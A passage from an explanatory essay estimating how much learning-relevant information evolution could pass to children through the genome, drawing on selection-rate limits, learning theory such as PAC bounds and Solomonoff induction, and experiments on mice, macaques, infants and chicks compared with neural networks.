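where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. The extra factor appears because C describes the choice of a single parent, and the next generation needs kN such choices. Under very strong selection on one gene, the choices are redundant. If only the carriers of one new mutation breed, every choice of a parent gives the same result, and the population gains just 1 bit per unit of cost, as in the older work. Weak selection uses the choices far more efficiently, and can gain up to N bits for the same cost. Kimura and Worden missed this because they left chance out of their models, according to Hledík and colleagues.

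Sex makes it easier to get above the old limit. The physicist David MacKay showed why in a 2003 textbook chapter, *Why have sex?*, using a model in which a genome has G genes, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Suppose G is 10,000 and individuals have 5,000 good genes on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half breeds, the parents average about 5,040. Mating shuffles their genes and produces a new generation with nearly the same spread around the higher average, so the next round of selection can add almost as much again. Without sex, children are copies of their parents apart from new mutations, and the best genome soon takes over, leaving little variation to select from. MacKay found that a population gains up to about 1 bit per generation without recombination (the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction), and on the order of √G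 bits with it.

The model favors sexual reproduction because it assumes each gene contributes to fitness independently. In real organisms, a gene's value often depends on which other genes are present, so shuffling genes can break up good combinations. √G is therefore better treated as a rate for ideal conditions than as an estimate for mammals.

Copying errors also destroy information, which might seem to restore a strict limit. Yudkowsky argued that every harmful mutation must eventually cause one death or one failure to reproduce, even if a mildly harmful one spreads further first. Mammals miscopy about one base in 100 million per generation. He concluded that 1 bit of selection per generation could maintain no more than about 100 million useful bases, or 25 megabytes.

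Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it did not give the expected result. As he explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, the mistake was to assume that each death removes only one mutation. The individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, so a single death can remove several. With random mating and G useful bases, removing the worse half of the population eliminates roughly √G mutations per individual, while copying adds μG, where μ is the error rate. The two balance when G is about 1/μ². For mammals that would be 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than they have. Real selection is much less precise, but there is no good argument for the 25-megabyte limit, and Yudkowsky has advised people not to cite it. Hledík and colleagues likewise find that, in a typical population, the selection needed to maintain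 information is probably less of a limit than the length of the genome, provided that most selection is weak.

They also calculate how fast information could accumulate in theory. With 10,000 breeding individuals and a modest cost of 0.03, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They add that this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Yudkowsky, too, thinks a rate near 1 bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution, and notes that species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation. In theory, then, information could accumulate much faster than Kimura and Worden thought, but nobody has shown that it did.

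### The human line since the split from chimpanzees

These limits matter most for abilities that only people have, since evolution had little time to produce them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at about 6 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is 240,000 generations. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. At 600 bits per generation, the total would be 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes.

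The differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes provide a check on these totals. According to Marcus's *Behold the Talking Chimp*, language and everything else that separates the two species comes from changes to no more than about 1.5 percent of the bases. That is 45 million bases, or about 22 million if half of the changes occurred on the human side. A list of each change's position and new base would take about 10 bits per change, or 230 million bits in total. (This ignores DNA that either species gained or lost.) The higher estimate of 144 million bits would mean that selection determined well over half of this list, which is hard to believe when only about a tenth of the genome shows constraint. If selection determined a tenth of the list, it added about 23 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Even this may be too high, because constrained DNA is by definition the part that changes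 least.

UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) describes work on human accelerated regions, which have changed ten times faster since humans and chimpanzees split than the rate expected in other mammals. Yin Shen and colleagues studied the effects of these regions in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cells. The work suggests that selection favored some changes to the brain, but it doesn't show how many bits those changes contain.

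The specifically human part of the inheritance is therefore probably between tens of kilobytes and a few megabytes, including changes to skin, digestion and immunity. That is too little for anything like a pretrained model, but it could include instructions to grow more of a brain structure that already works, and Zador thinks this is largely what happened. He finds no evidence that the human brain relies on any basic principle that is absent in a mouse, and suggests that much of human intelligence comes from a more elaborate neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. If so, most of the inheritance that helps a child learn is much older than our species, and other mammals share it.

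The genome could have gained even less information about abilities that arose more recently. Over the 4,000 generations of the last 100,000 years, selection could have added 4,000 bits at the slow rate and 2.4 million at the fast one. Both figures are below the 12.5 million bits that an adult knows about a language. But the lower one is more than five times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for syntax, so even slow, recent selection could have had some effect on how easily children learn grammar.

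### Is the genome too small for evolution to count as pretraining?

Patel argues that a genome of 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, cannot store the parameters that billions of years of evolution supposedly pretrained. He thinks evolution instead found good hyperparameters (the settings that engineers choose before training starts) and good loss functions (the formulas that define what counts as an error). The equivalent of training the parameters would then take place within each lifetime, as in Byrnes's comparison of evolution with an engineer. Patel credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the idea that the loss functions were the more important discovery.

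Two of the figures need correcting, though the corrections roughly cancel out. Three gigabytes is the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each base, but the bases carry only 750 megabytes of information. The protein-coding share also understates how much DNA matters. Of the 101 million constrained bases that Christmas and colleagues could identify individually, 80 percent lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Many of these presumably help to control when and where genes are active, which is the sort of information needed to build a brain. Patel's percentages would give 8 to 15 megabytes, and counting all constrained DNA would give 83, both far below 10 terabytes.

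An older version of the argument is based on the number of genes. In his book *Human Natures* (2000), the biologist Paul Ehrlich described a "gene shortage". People were then thought to have about 100,000 genes. With at least 100 trillion synapses in the brain, that meant at least a billion synapses per gene. Ehrlich concluded that genes could hardly control more than the most general aspects of human behavior. Biologists now count no more than about 25,000 protein-coding genes, which raises the ratio to at least 4 billion synapses per gene.

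Marcus replied in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) that Ehrlich had misunderstood what genes do. Marcus compares a gene to an IF-THEN line in a computer program: if certain chemical conditions hold in a cell, the cell makes a certain protein. A gene doesn't stand for a part of the brain or a group of synapses. Every cell has the whole program, so a single rule can operate in millions of cells at once, and the product of one rule can trigger others. The number of genes is therefore a poor guide to the complexity of the result. *C. elegans* has about 20,000 genes, not many fewer than we have, but its nervous system has only 302 neurons.

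Biologists know of many growth rules that work this way. Shuvaev and colleagues describe rules by which a growing nerve fiber finds its target using molecules on the surfaces of other cells. Much of the brain also consists of repeated modules, so one set of instructions can produce many of them. As an extreme case, Zador imagines a nervous system in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors. One sentence describes this network whether it has a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. A genome therefore does not need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits to produce 10¹⁴ synapses.

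This is a good answer to Ehrlich, but rules don't create extra capacity. A genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits has at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ possible versions, so it can specify at most that many of the 2 to the power of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible wiring plans. Nearly all conceivable brains therefore can't be specified by any genome of that size. Evolution can select only among brains regular enough to have a short description, and whatever is irregular in a real brain has to come from experience or chance. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that simple growth rules readily produce repeated circuits like those in the retina, but don't by themselves explain specialized knowledge, such as a spider's ability to build a web. Each ability of this kind requires additional bits in the genome.

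So Patel is right that evolution can't have given children the equivalent of a frontier model's weights. But evolution could have supplied more than settings and loss functions, because a genome could also specify useful starting weights if they were regular enough to compress. Fitting 10 terabytes of weights into 83 megabytes would require compressing them by a factor of about 120,000, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a small trained network by a factor of 322 with little loss of skill. But children would need to inherit only something like Karpathy's "cognitive core", without the facts that a language model also stores. Nobody has measured how large such a core is, but Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for a whole language suggests that it could be small.

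Another reply to Patel is that if nearly 90 percent of the genome shows no constraint, it had room for more information, and evolution could presumably have passed on more if that had been useful. Genome length isn't fixed either. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, which fits his suggestion that the genomic bottleneck is an advantage.

The spare DNA suggests that the genome's length isn't what limits inherited knowledge. But this doesn't support the idea that evolution pretrained the brain in detail, because it means the genome holds even less information than its length allows. Something else must be the limit. It could be copying errors, since useful DNA needs continual selection against them, while unused DNA takes few resources to keep. Selection may also have added information slowly, and it can't keep up with fast changes in the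 surroundings or record what parents learn.

A child also inherits more than the genome. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and a fertilized egg already contains proteins, membranes and other machinery from the mother. In principle, the length of the DNA could understate what a child inherits, just as a compressed file can be very short if the computer already has a large program for unpacking it. But the egg probably adds little that is specific to the brain. Its machinery has to support every kind of tissue, and the mother's genes encode most of its proteins, so counting those proteins in full would count much of the same information twice.

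The environment supplies far more. Genes can leave part of the brain's wiring to signals that light, sound, gravity and other people reliably produce. In the visual cortex, for instance, neighboring cells tend to respond to edges at the same angle. Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple rules that depend on the cells' activity can produce this arrangement, so the genome doesn't have to specify each cell's preferred angle. But where that activity comes from the outside world, the child took in the information in the resulting circuit after development began. That information should count as the child's own data, because adding it to evolution's contribution would overstate what the child inherited.

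## How much data can a small inherited prior save?

The genome holds at most 750 megabytes, too little to contain the weights of a large model, but it could still save a child a great deal of data. A short rule can exclude an enormous number of wrong answers that the learner would otherwise need data to exclude. How much data the rule saves depends on the learner's world and on how well the learner would have done without the rule.

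### From hypotheses to examples

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded a theory of how many examples a learner needs. In its simplest case, a learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses. Each is a rule for answering yes-or-no questions, and one of them is always right. The learner sees m random examples with the correct answers and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard result, in which |H| is the number of hypotheses:

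m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every hypothesis consistent with all of them is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

To prove the formula, call a hypothesis bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

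The size of the set matters only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to pick out one member. If ε and δ are both 1 percent, each bit adds about 69 examples to the number required. A set of 2^1,000,000 hypotheses then needs about 69 million examples, and a set of 2^1,000 needs about 70,000.

The rule that picks the smaller set out of the larger one can be very short. A network with a million on/off weights, arranged as 1,000 detectors of 1,000 weights each, has 2^1,000,000 possible settings. If all the detectors have to be identical, it has only 2^1,000, because one detector determines the rest. That rule takes one sentence to state, or perhaps 300 bits in a suitable code, yet it lowers the number of examples in the formula by a factor of almost 1,000.

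Few sets of hypotheses can be described so briefly. A genome could pass on an arbitrary selection of 2^1,000 hypotheses only by listing them, which is impossible. So evolution can save this much data only where the world has a regularity with a short description, and only if the inherited rule is true.

The formula gives a number of examples that is enough but may not be necessary, so a learner without the rule might need far fewer than 69 million. To show that built-in structure saves data, one has to prove that learners without it need more.

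### The same detector at every position

Convolution, which applies the same feature detector at every position in an image, is the real-world version of this rule, and theorists have proved such results for it. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) studies artificial images made of k patches with d numbers each. One patch contains a pattern, which may be positive or negative, and the others contain only noise. The network must output the sign of the pattern wherever it appears.

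| Network | Examples needed, without constant factors | With k = 100 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional: one shared detector | about k + d | 200 |
| A separate detector for each patch | at least kd | 10,000 |
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 1,000,000 |

The fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and then learn the same pattern separately in each one. Giving each patch its own detector removes the first task, and sharing one detector across all the patches removes both.

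However, the lower limits in the table apply only to gradient descent and similar training methods. A fully connected network can represent everything that a convolutional one can, so a cleverer method could search for solutions with identical detectors and remove the fully connected network's disadvantage. The value of the built-in structure therefore depends partly on how weak the learning method is.

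The saving also depends on the data. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained networks to imitate a convolutional network, so the assumption of identical detectors was exactly right. When the P positions in the input were independent of each other, sharing made learning exactly P times faster. But positions in natural images are correlated, and in the model such correlations could shrink the advantage. When Mori and Weber tuned the size of the training steps for each network, separate detectors gave lower errors early in training, and shared detectors gave lower errors later.

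Convolution takes only a few lines of code. A brain probably can't copy it exactly, because biologists know of no mechanism that transfers a learned change from one synapse to all the matching ones. But growth rules can give every part of the visual cortex a similar circuit before learning starts, which could provide some of the same benefit.

### Bias and variance

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat made a general case for built-in structure in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a new sample from the same source. Apart from noise in the data, its average squared error is

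error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the learner's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Bias in this statistical sense is always an error, whereas an inductive bias may be correct. Strong assumptions reduce variance but add bias if they are wrong.

Suppose a flexible learner has no bias and a variance of 100/n after n examples. A learner with strong, slightly wrong assumptions has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4/n. After 10 examples their errors are 10 and 1.4, so the assumptions help a lot. After 1,000 examples the errors are 0.1 and about 1, so the flexible learner does better. Likewise, a child with 100 million words may need assumptions that a language model with trillions doesn't.

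Geman and his colleagues concluded that a learner with few assumptions would need impractically large training sets for hard problems such as perception, so the important structure had to be there from the start. Zador uses the same trade-off to explain why large networks need so much labeled data. Later experience supports this argument only in part. Networks with far more weights than training examples often predict well, so the number of weights is a poor measure of a network's flexibility in practice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) attributes much of their success to a preference for simple functions, which nobody deliberately built in.

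Every learner has to favor some patterns over others because, according to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm can do well on every possible source of data. In the simplest case, all sequences of bits are equally likely. Whatever a learner has seen so far, the next bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every method is right half the time on average. A method that beats chance on some sequences must therefore do worse than chance on others.

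The theorem guarantees that children have an inductive bias. It doesn't show that the bias is large, specific to language, or absent from networks, because even a general preference for simple explanations would satisfy it.

### An ideal learner would gain little from a short prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that has only a preference of this kind. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every computer program as an explanation. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so every 10 extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The learner averages the programs' predictions by weight. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to lower the weights of programs that predicted badly.

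Theorists usually score such a learner by its log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit if p was a half and about 10 bits if it was a thousandth. Now take any rival predictor that a program of K bits can run. If P(x) is the probability that the universal learner gave to all the data x, and Q(x) is the rival's, then

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × Q(x),

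because P is a weighted sum that includes Q, and no term in the sum is negative. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the universal learner ≤ total loss of the rival + K bits.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) derives that if the rival starts with useful knowledge that fits into 1,000 bits, the universal learner falls behind by at most 1,000 bits in total, however much data they see. After 100,000 observations, that averages at most 0.01 bits per observation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar limit on how far the learner's probabilities depart from the true ones, so the learner masters simple environments faster than complex ones.

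This is consistent with the example of the 1,000 detectors, in which a 300-bit rule saved up to 69 million examples, because the two cases assume different learners without the rule. The learner in that example treats all settings of the million weights as equally likely, so each has a prior probability of 2^(−1,000,000). The universal learner gives about 2^(−1,300) to a setting with identical detectors, because a short program can generate it. Building in the rule would therefore save the universal learner only about 300 bits of loss. A short prior helps greatly only when the learner without it would not already favor the same hypotheses.

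In principle, then, a general learner with no evolutionary history could be almost as sample-efficient as one that inherits a short prior. But a prior long enough to use all 83 megabytes of the genome's constrained DNA might save even an ideal learner more than 600 million bits.

One difficulty with using this learner as a standard is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Any sequence, however complex, has a very short program on some universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter would allow only "natural" machines, those with no such special cases built in, but concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural". The choice of language can therefore introduce a prior without anyone noticing.

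A more serious difficulty is that nobody can build the ideal learner. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no predictor a computer can run can keep the guarantee. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always adding a bit to which it gives a probability of no more than one half. The sequence therefore has a simple explanation, but the predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit.

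### How far real networks fall short

A real learner might still come close enough to the ideal for practical purposes. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to get there by training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much of the guarantee survives if the result is slightly imperfect. Let η be the network's average excess loss over the ideal learner, in bits, on the mixture of environments used for training. In an environment that takes K bits to describe, the ideal learner's total squared error is on the order of K at most. The network's error can be on the order of

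K + η × 2^K.

If η is only 0.001 and K is 30, the second term is about a million. A 30-bit environment makes up roughly a billionth of the training mixture, so a network that guesses at random there for a million steps adds only about 0.001 bits to its average loss.

This is the worst case. If environments appear as often as they did in training, the average excess error is only on the order of η. A learner can therefore do well on average and still learn very slowly in an unusual environment, and a short prior that made this environment less unusual could save an enormous amount of data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the related point that accurate prediction does not by itself show that a language model weighs explanations as Solomonoff's learner does.

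Li and Teng assume a network that has already trained on a broad mixture. A network with random weights is presumably much further from the ideal. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) found that, on artificial languages, an ordinary network needed about 10 times as many examples as a learner with a suitable prior. Giving the network this prior nearly closed the gap.

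Limited computing power is another reason real learners fall short. Valiant's theory gives the number of examples that determine a good hypothesis, but not a practical way to find it. Aaronson mentions the problem of inferring a grammar from random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For some standard classes of formal grammar, any fast method that always worked would also break widely used codes such as RSA.

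That result concerns the hardest grammars in each class, and human languages may be among the easy ones. But it shows that a prior can save computation as well as data. A few inherited bits that excluded the hard grammars could make an otherwise infeasible search manageable.

### Evolution's share of the work

The computer scientist Eric Baum took this idea further in *What Is Thought?* (2004). He describes the mind as the product of a compact program in the genome and claims that evolution did most of the computation needed to produce it. He thinks children learn fast because this program has already narrowed down what they have to consider. Baum doesn't see the genome's small size as an objection, because a short program can still be hard to find. A useful 1,000-bit rule, for example, is one of 2^1,000 possible strings of that length.

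Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, provides some mathematics for such a division of labor. His learner faces many related tasks and has to find a set of hypotheses that contains a good solution to each of them. Handwriting is one of his examples. A step that corrects small rotations of an image helps with every character, so a learner can discover it from some characters and use it on others. For neural networks that share one set of features across n tasks, the number of examples needed per task is on the order of

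a + b/n,

where a is the number a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the possible sets of features are. Suppose a is 100 and b is a million. A single task then needs about a million examples, while 10,000 tasks need about 200 each. Once the learner has seen enough tasks, a new one from the same family needs only about 100. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a system learned from 400 Japanese characters how to measure the similarity of two images, and then used this measure unchanged to learn 2,600 new characters.

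If each lifetime counts as a task, a child who inherits good features needs only *a* examples, while a network that starts from random weights needs *b* more. The theorem explains how experience spread over many lives could reduce the number of examples each new life needs.

But evolution would need far more lives than the formula gives, because selection acts only through births and deaths. The small genome has an opposite effect because it restricts which features evolution can pass on, which makes b smaller. This fits Zador's suggestion that the genomic bottleneck favors general rules.

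Baum's claim about computation is harder to assess. Evolution has certainly gone through an immense number of variations, but gradient descent may find some of the same structure with much less computation, so the amount of work evolution did is a poor guide to how much engineers would have to repeat. Pretraining on many tasks can also cover b, so the theorem gives no reason to favor evolution over other ways of acquiring a prior.

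### A child's 100 million words

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that printed English carries roughly 1 bit per letter. An average word is 5 to 6 characters long, counting the space, so it carries about 6 bits. A child's 100 million words then contain very roughly 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes. This is a tenth of the genome's raw capacity and slightly less than the genome's constrained DNA could hold.

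Capacity alone therefore can't rule out a large innate contribution to language. The child's total input is larger than 600 million bits, though, because that figure leaves out tone of voice and everything the child sees while people talk.

Most of the information in those words is about everyday matters, such as whose shoes are wet and what is for lunch, rather than about English. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult knows 12.5 million bits about the language, which is only about 2 percent of the total. Suppose a program of that length could predict English as well as an adult can. A universal learner with no inheritance would then lose at most 12.5 million bits more than the adult, or an eighth of a bit per word over 100 million words. The program would have to be longer, because the estimate leaves out general knowledge of the world. If it were ten times as long, the average extra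 loss would still be at most 1.25 bits per word. An ideal learner could therefore get fairly close to adult prediction from the words a child hears, without any innate grammar.

For syntax the contrast is sharper. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a learner needs about 700 bits of syntactic knowledge. Roughly 120 words carry that much information, so inheriting all of it would save an ideal learner almost nothing. A cruder learner, which picks any grammar that fits, would need about 49,000 sentences to choose among 2^700 grammars with ε and δ at 1 percent. If sentences average 5 words, a child hears 20 million of them by the age of 12. By the same formula, that is enough to choose among 2^288,000 grammars, so a grammar could take up 36 kilobytes and still be learnable.

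These figures make learning look easier than it is. The formula assumes that the sentences are independent and labeled as grammatical or not, but children hear many near-repeats and few labeled mistakes. It also assumes that the learner can search the whole set, which the result about codes makes doubtful. Still, a shortage of words is not by itself a good argument that grammar must be innate.

Networks trained on 100 million words do much worse than children, so they are far from ideal learners. Griffiths and colleagues think networks lack human-like inductive biases. These biases could be quite simple, because the results on convolution show that a small amount of the right structure can make a very large difference. But the universal-learner bound shows that a learning method closer to the ideal could make up for the lack of that structure.

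## What do animals and infants have before they learn?

A short inherited rule could greatly reduce the data a child needs, but we can't use mathematics to find out whether evolution supplied one. Biologists look for such rules by changing what a young animal experiences and seeing what develops anyway. An animal might inherit a behavior, such as walking; a way of perceiving, such as seeing a scene as separate objects; or an ability to learn new things from little experience.

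The gap between children and neural networks is in how fast they learn. Innate behavior does little to explain this gap, since a spider that can hunt from birth may learn almost nothing afterwards. Innate perception matters more, because a learner that already sees objects has less to learn about them.

### Walking and burrowing

Zador mentions that a foal can walk within hours of birth, and suspects that even a very clever algorithm couldn't learn to do this in that time. But a foal spends about 11 months in the womb and moves its legs there, so some of its skill could come from practice before birth. It can't have practiced standing under its own weight, though.

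Burrowing mice are better evidence, because biologists can separate the effects of genes and upbringing. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* explains that all mice of the genus *Peromyscus* dig with the same rhythmic head and limb movements, but their burrows differ. The deer mouse makes a small, simple burrow, while the oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises almost to the surface. According to Zador, pups raised by foster mothers of another species later build the burrows of their biological parents. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* adds that mice still dig the burrows typical of their species after several generations in the laboratory, so they are unlikely to be copying their elders.

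According to the same review, the oldfield mouse's burrow probably evolved through changes at only a handful of places in the genome. Some affect the length of the entrance tunnel, and others affect whether there is an escape tunnel. If there were five such places with two possible versions each, they would hold 5 bits. That is far too little to describe how to dig a burrow, but it could be enough to modify a digging program that the mouse's ancestors already had. Selection could make a change of this size even at a rate of only 1 bit per generation.

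The mice show that a genome can specify a complicated behavior, not only general machinery for learning. This is compatible with Byrnes's view that the cortex starts without pretraining, because the fostering studies don't show which part of the brain contains the digging program. They also don't measure how quickly mice learn.

Another of Zador's examples bears more directly on speed of learning. Rats have "place cells" in the hippocampus, each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular spot, and together these cells form a map. Young rats form a map the first time they explore an open area outside the nest. The area is new to them, so the map's content has to come from experience, but the readiness to make maps seems to be innate. A rat born with this readiness needs less data to find its way around, even though its genes contain no information about where anything is.

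### Monkeys that had never seen a face

People and monkeys have patches of visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The patches are in roughly the same places in every member of a species, which suggests that genes might put them there. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested this by raising three macaques that never saw a face. The people who fed and played with them wore welders' masks. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, although the three could hear and smell them. Four more macaques grew up normally.

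The researchers then scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures. The normally reared monkeys had clear face patches by about 200 days of age. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent ones, or none. They did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and their visual cortex had a normal map of the visual field. In every scan of every deprived monkey, the region that normally contains face patches had more spots that responded selectively to hands than to faces.

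Three animals are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. But the hand, body and scene patches were spared, which is very unlikely in a general failure of development, so experience with faces must be necessary for face patches to form or survive. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Arcaro and colleagues followed four infant macaques with normal experience and report that the patches were absent at birth and emerged over the first five or six months, which supports the same conclusion.

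In *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) argue that a monkey inherits a map of the visual field, not a face detector. In the part of the map that serves central vision, cells respond best to small, curved shapes. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces keep stimulating this part, and it gradually becomes specialized for them. The theory also explains why readers have a region for text in much the same place, though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a text detector. Adults who played a lot of Pokémon as children also have regions that respond selectively to the game's characters.

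Studies of people blind from birth provide some evidence on the other side. In these people, touch or sound related to faces activates the area that responds to faces in sighted people. Some researchers conclude that genes reserve this area for faces. Arcaro and Livingstone reply that the brain's maps for vision, touch and hearing are already aligned at birth, so signals from the fingers could reach the matching part of the visual map even if genes don't reserve the area for faces. This explanation is possible but more speculative than their account of the monkeys.

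An animal could also inherit an interest in faces without inheriting a face detector, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that saw no faces for several months and still preferred looking at them, whether the faces were human or monkey. They later came to prefer whichever kind they saw most. But the monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised had no preference for faces and looked at hands instead. Perhaps an early preference faded during a year in which all their food and company came from hands. An inherited interest in faces could speed up learning by making the young animal collect the data it needs, and a rule about where to look takes few bits to encode.

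An animal without a face patch may still be able to tell faces apart. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture that contained a face from the training data of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. The network could still classify and distinguish faces with no significant loss of skill. It also developed groups of units that responded selectively to faces, though these were less specialized than usual. Learning about other objects can therefore provide much of what a learner needs to recognize faces.

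### What two-month-old infants see

Researchers can't keep faces or objects away from a human baby, so they try to test babies who have had little experience. The largest such study so far is *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scanned 130 awake infants of about two months while showing them pictures from 12 categories, such as cats, birds, trees and shopping carts. Scans from 101 of them were usable, as were scans from 44 infants at nine months. Seventeen adults provided a comparison.

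The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of pictures, concentrating on the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognize things. At two months, pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns there than pictures from different categories, even after the researchers allowed for size, color and two simple measures of shape. A division between animate and inanimate things was also present at two months, but it was weak. Its correlation with the brain patterns was 0.20, compared with 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Infants don't show this division in where they look until they are about 10 months old, so a test of behavior would have missed it.

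The infants' brain patterns also resembled those of a trained image network more than those of the same network with random weights. O'Doherty and colleagues conclude that the features in the infants' brains could be learned from visual input. The infants may not have learned them that way, though, since evolution could have built in the same features if they were useful. The researchers leave open whether the categories are present at birth or learned in the first two months.

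By two months, an infant has seen enough that its visual system is no longer untrained, even though the images are blurry and most are nearly identical to the one before. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) cites an estimate that a brain learns from what it sees about 10 times a second. At that rate, an infant who is awake for 8 hours a day would receive 288,000 images a day, or about 17 million in 60 days. ImageNet, a collection that many researchers use to train image networks, has 14 million.

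### Chicks and networks with the same view

Newly hatched chicks can walk and look after themselves, so researchers can control everything they see from the start. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and puts each one alone in a chamber with screens for two of its walls. For the first several days, the only object the chick sees is a virtual one on a screen. The chick imprints on this object, which means it becomes attached to it and tries to stay close. The researchers then show the familiar object on one screen and a new object on the other. A chick that spends more time near the familiar object has recognized it. The chambers run automatically, so the researchers can collect hundreds of trials from each chick.

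To compare chicks with machines, the group builds a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated animal moves around in it, and a network that starts with random weights trains on the images from the animal's viewpoint. The chick and the network therefore learn from the same limited environment, whereas a comparison would normally match a chick that has seen one object with a network trained on millions of photographs.

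In one experiment, 35 chicks spent a week with an object that turned back and forth through only 60 degrees. They then recognized it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when an unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to the view they had seen than the new view was.

Pandey and colleagues gave the same task to vision transformers. This is a hard test for networks, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about space than convolutional networks and are reputed to need more data. The researchers trained them without labels to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds in similar ways, because successive views usually show the same object. After training on 80,000 images, the transformers recognized the object from new viewpoints at least as well as the chicks did.

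At 10 images a second, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of looking. The networks were trained on each image 100 times, or 8 million presentations in total. If chicks learn from 10 images a second and sleep half the time, they receive about 3 million images in their first week. This comparison depends on an uncertain estimate of how often a brain learns, but it doesn't suggest a gap nearly as large as the one for language.

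Built-in structure helped networks recognize objects even before training. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks of different depths before and after training. With random weights, a 10-layer network scored 60 percent and a 34-layer network scored 76 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. With the most successful training method, the 10-layer network rose to 89 percent, the best final score, while the 34-layer network gained only about 4 percentage points.

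The networks in both studies had help that the chicks did not. To get an answer out of each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labeled pictures of both objects. The chicks had never seen the second object before the test, and nobody told them which was which. In the main tests, the classifier also learned from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The transformers kept up with the chicks when the classifier learned from only one range, but it still received labels for both objects. Without any labels, a transformer did better than chance. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn useful features from a chick's view of the world, but they do not show that it can learn to use them as a chick does.

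A later experiment tested this by having networks control the movements of simulated chicks. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used results from 35 real chicks that had spent five days with one object in front of one background. Because the two always appeared together, a learner that relies only on what occurs together has no basis for separating them. The real chicks still recognized the object in front of new backgrounds. The simulated chicks, rewarded for making the object fill more of their view, learned to approach it but failed when the background changed.

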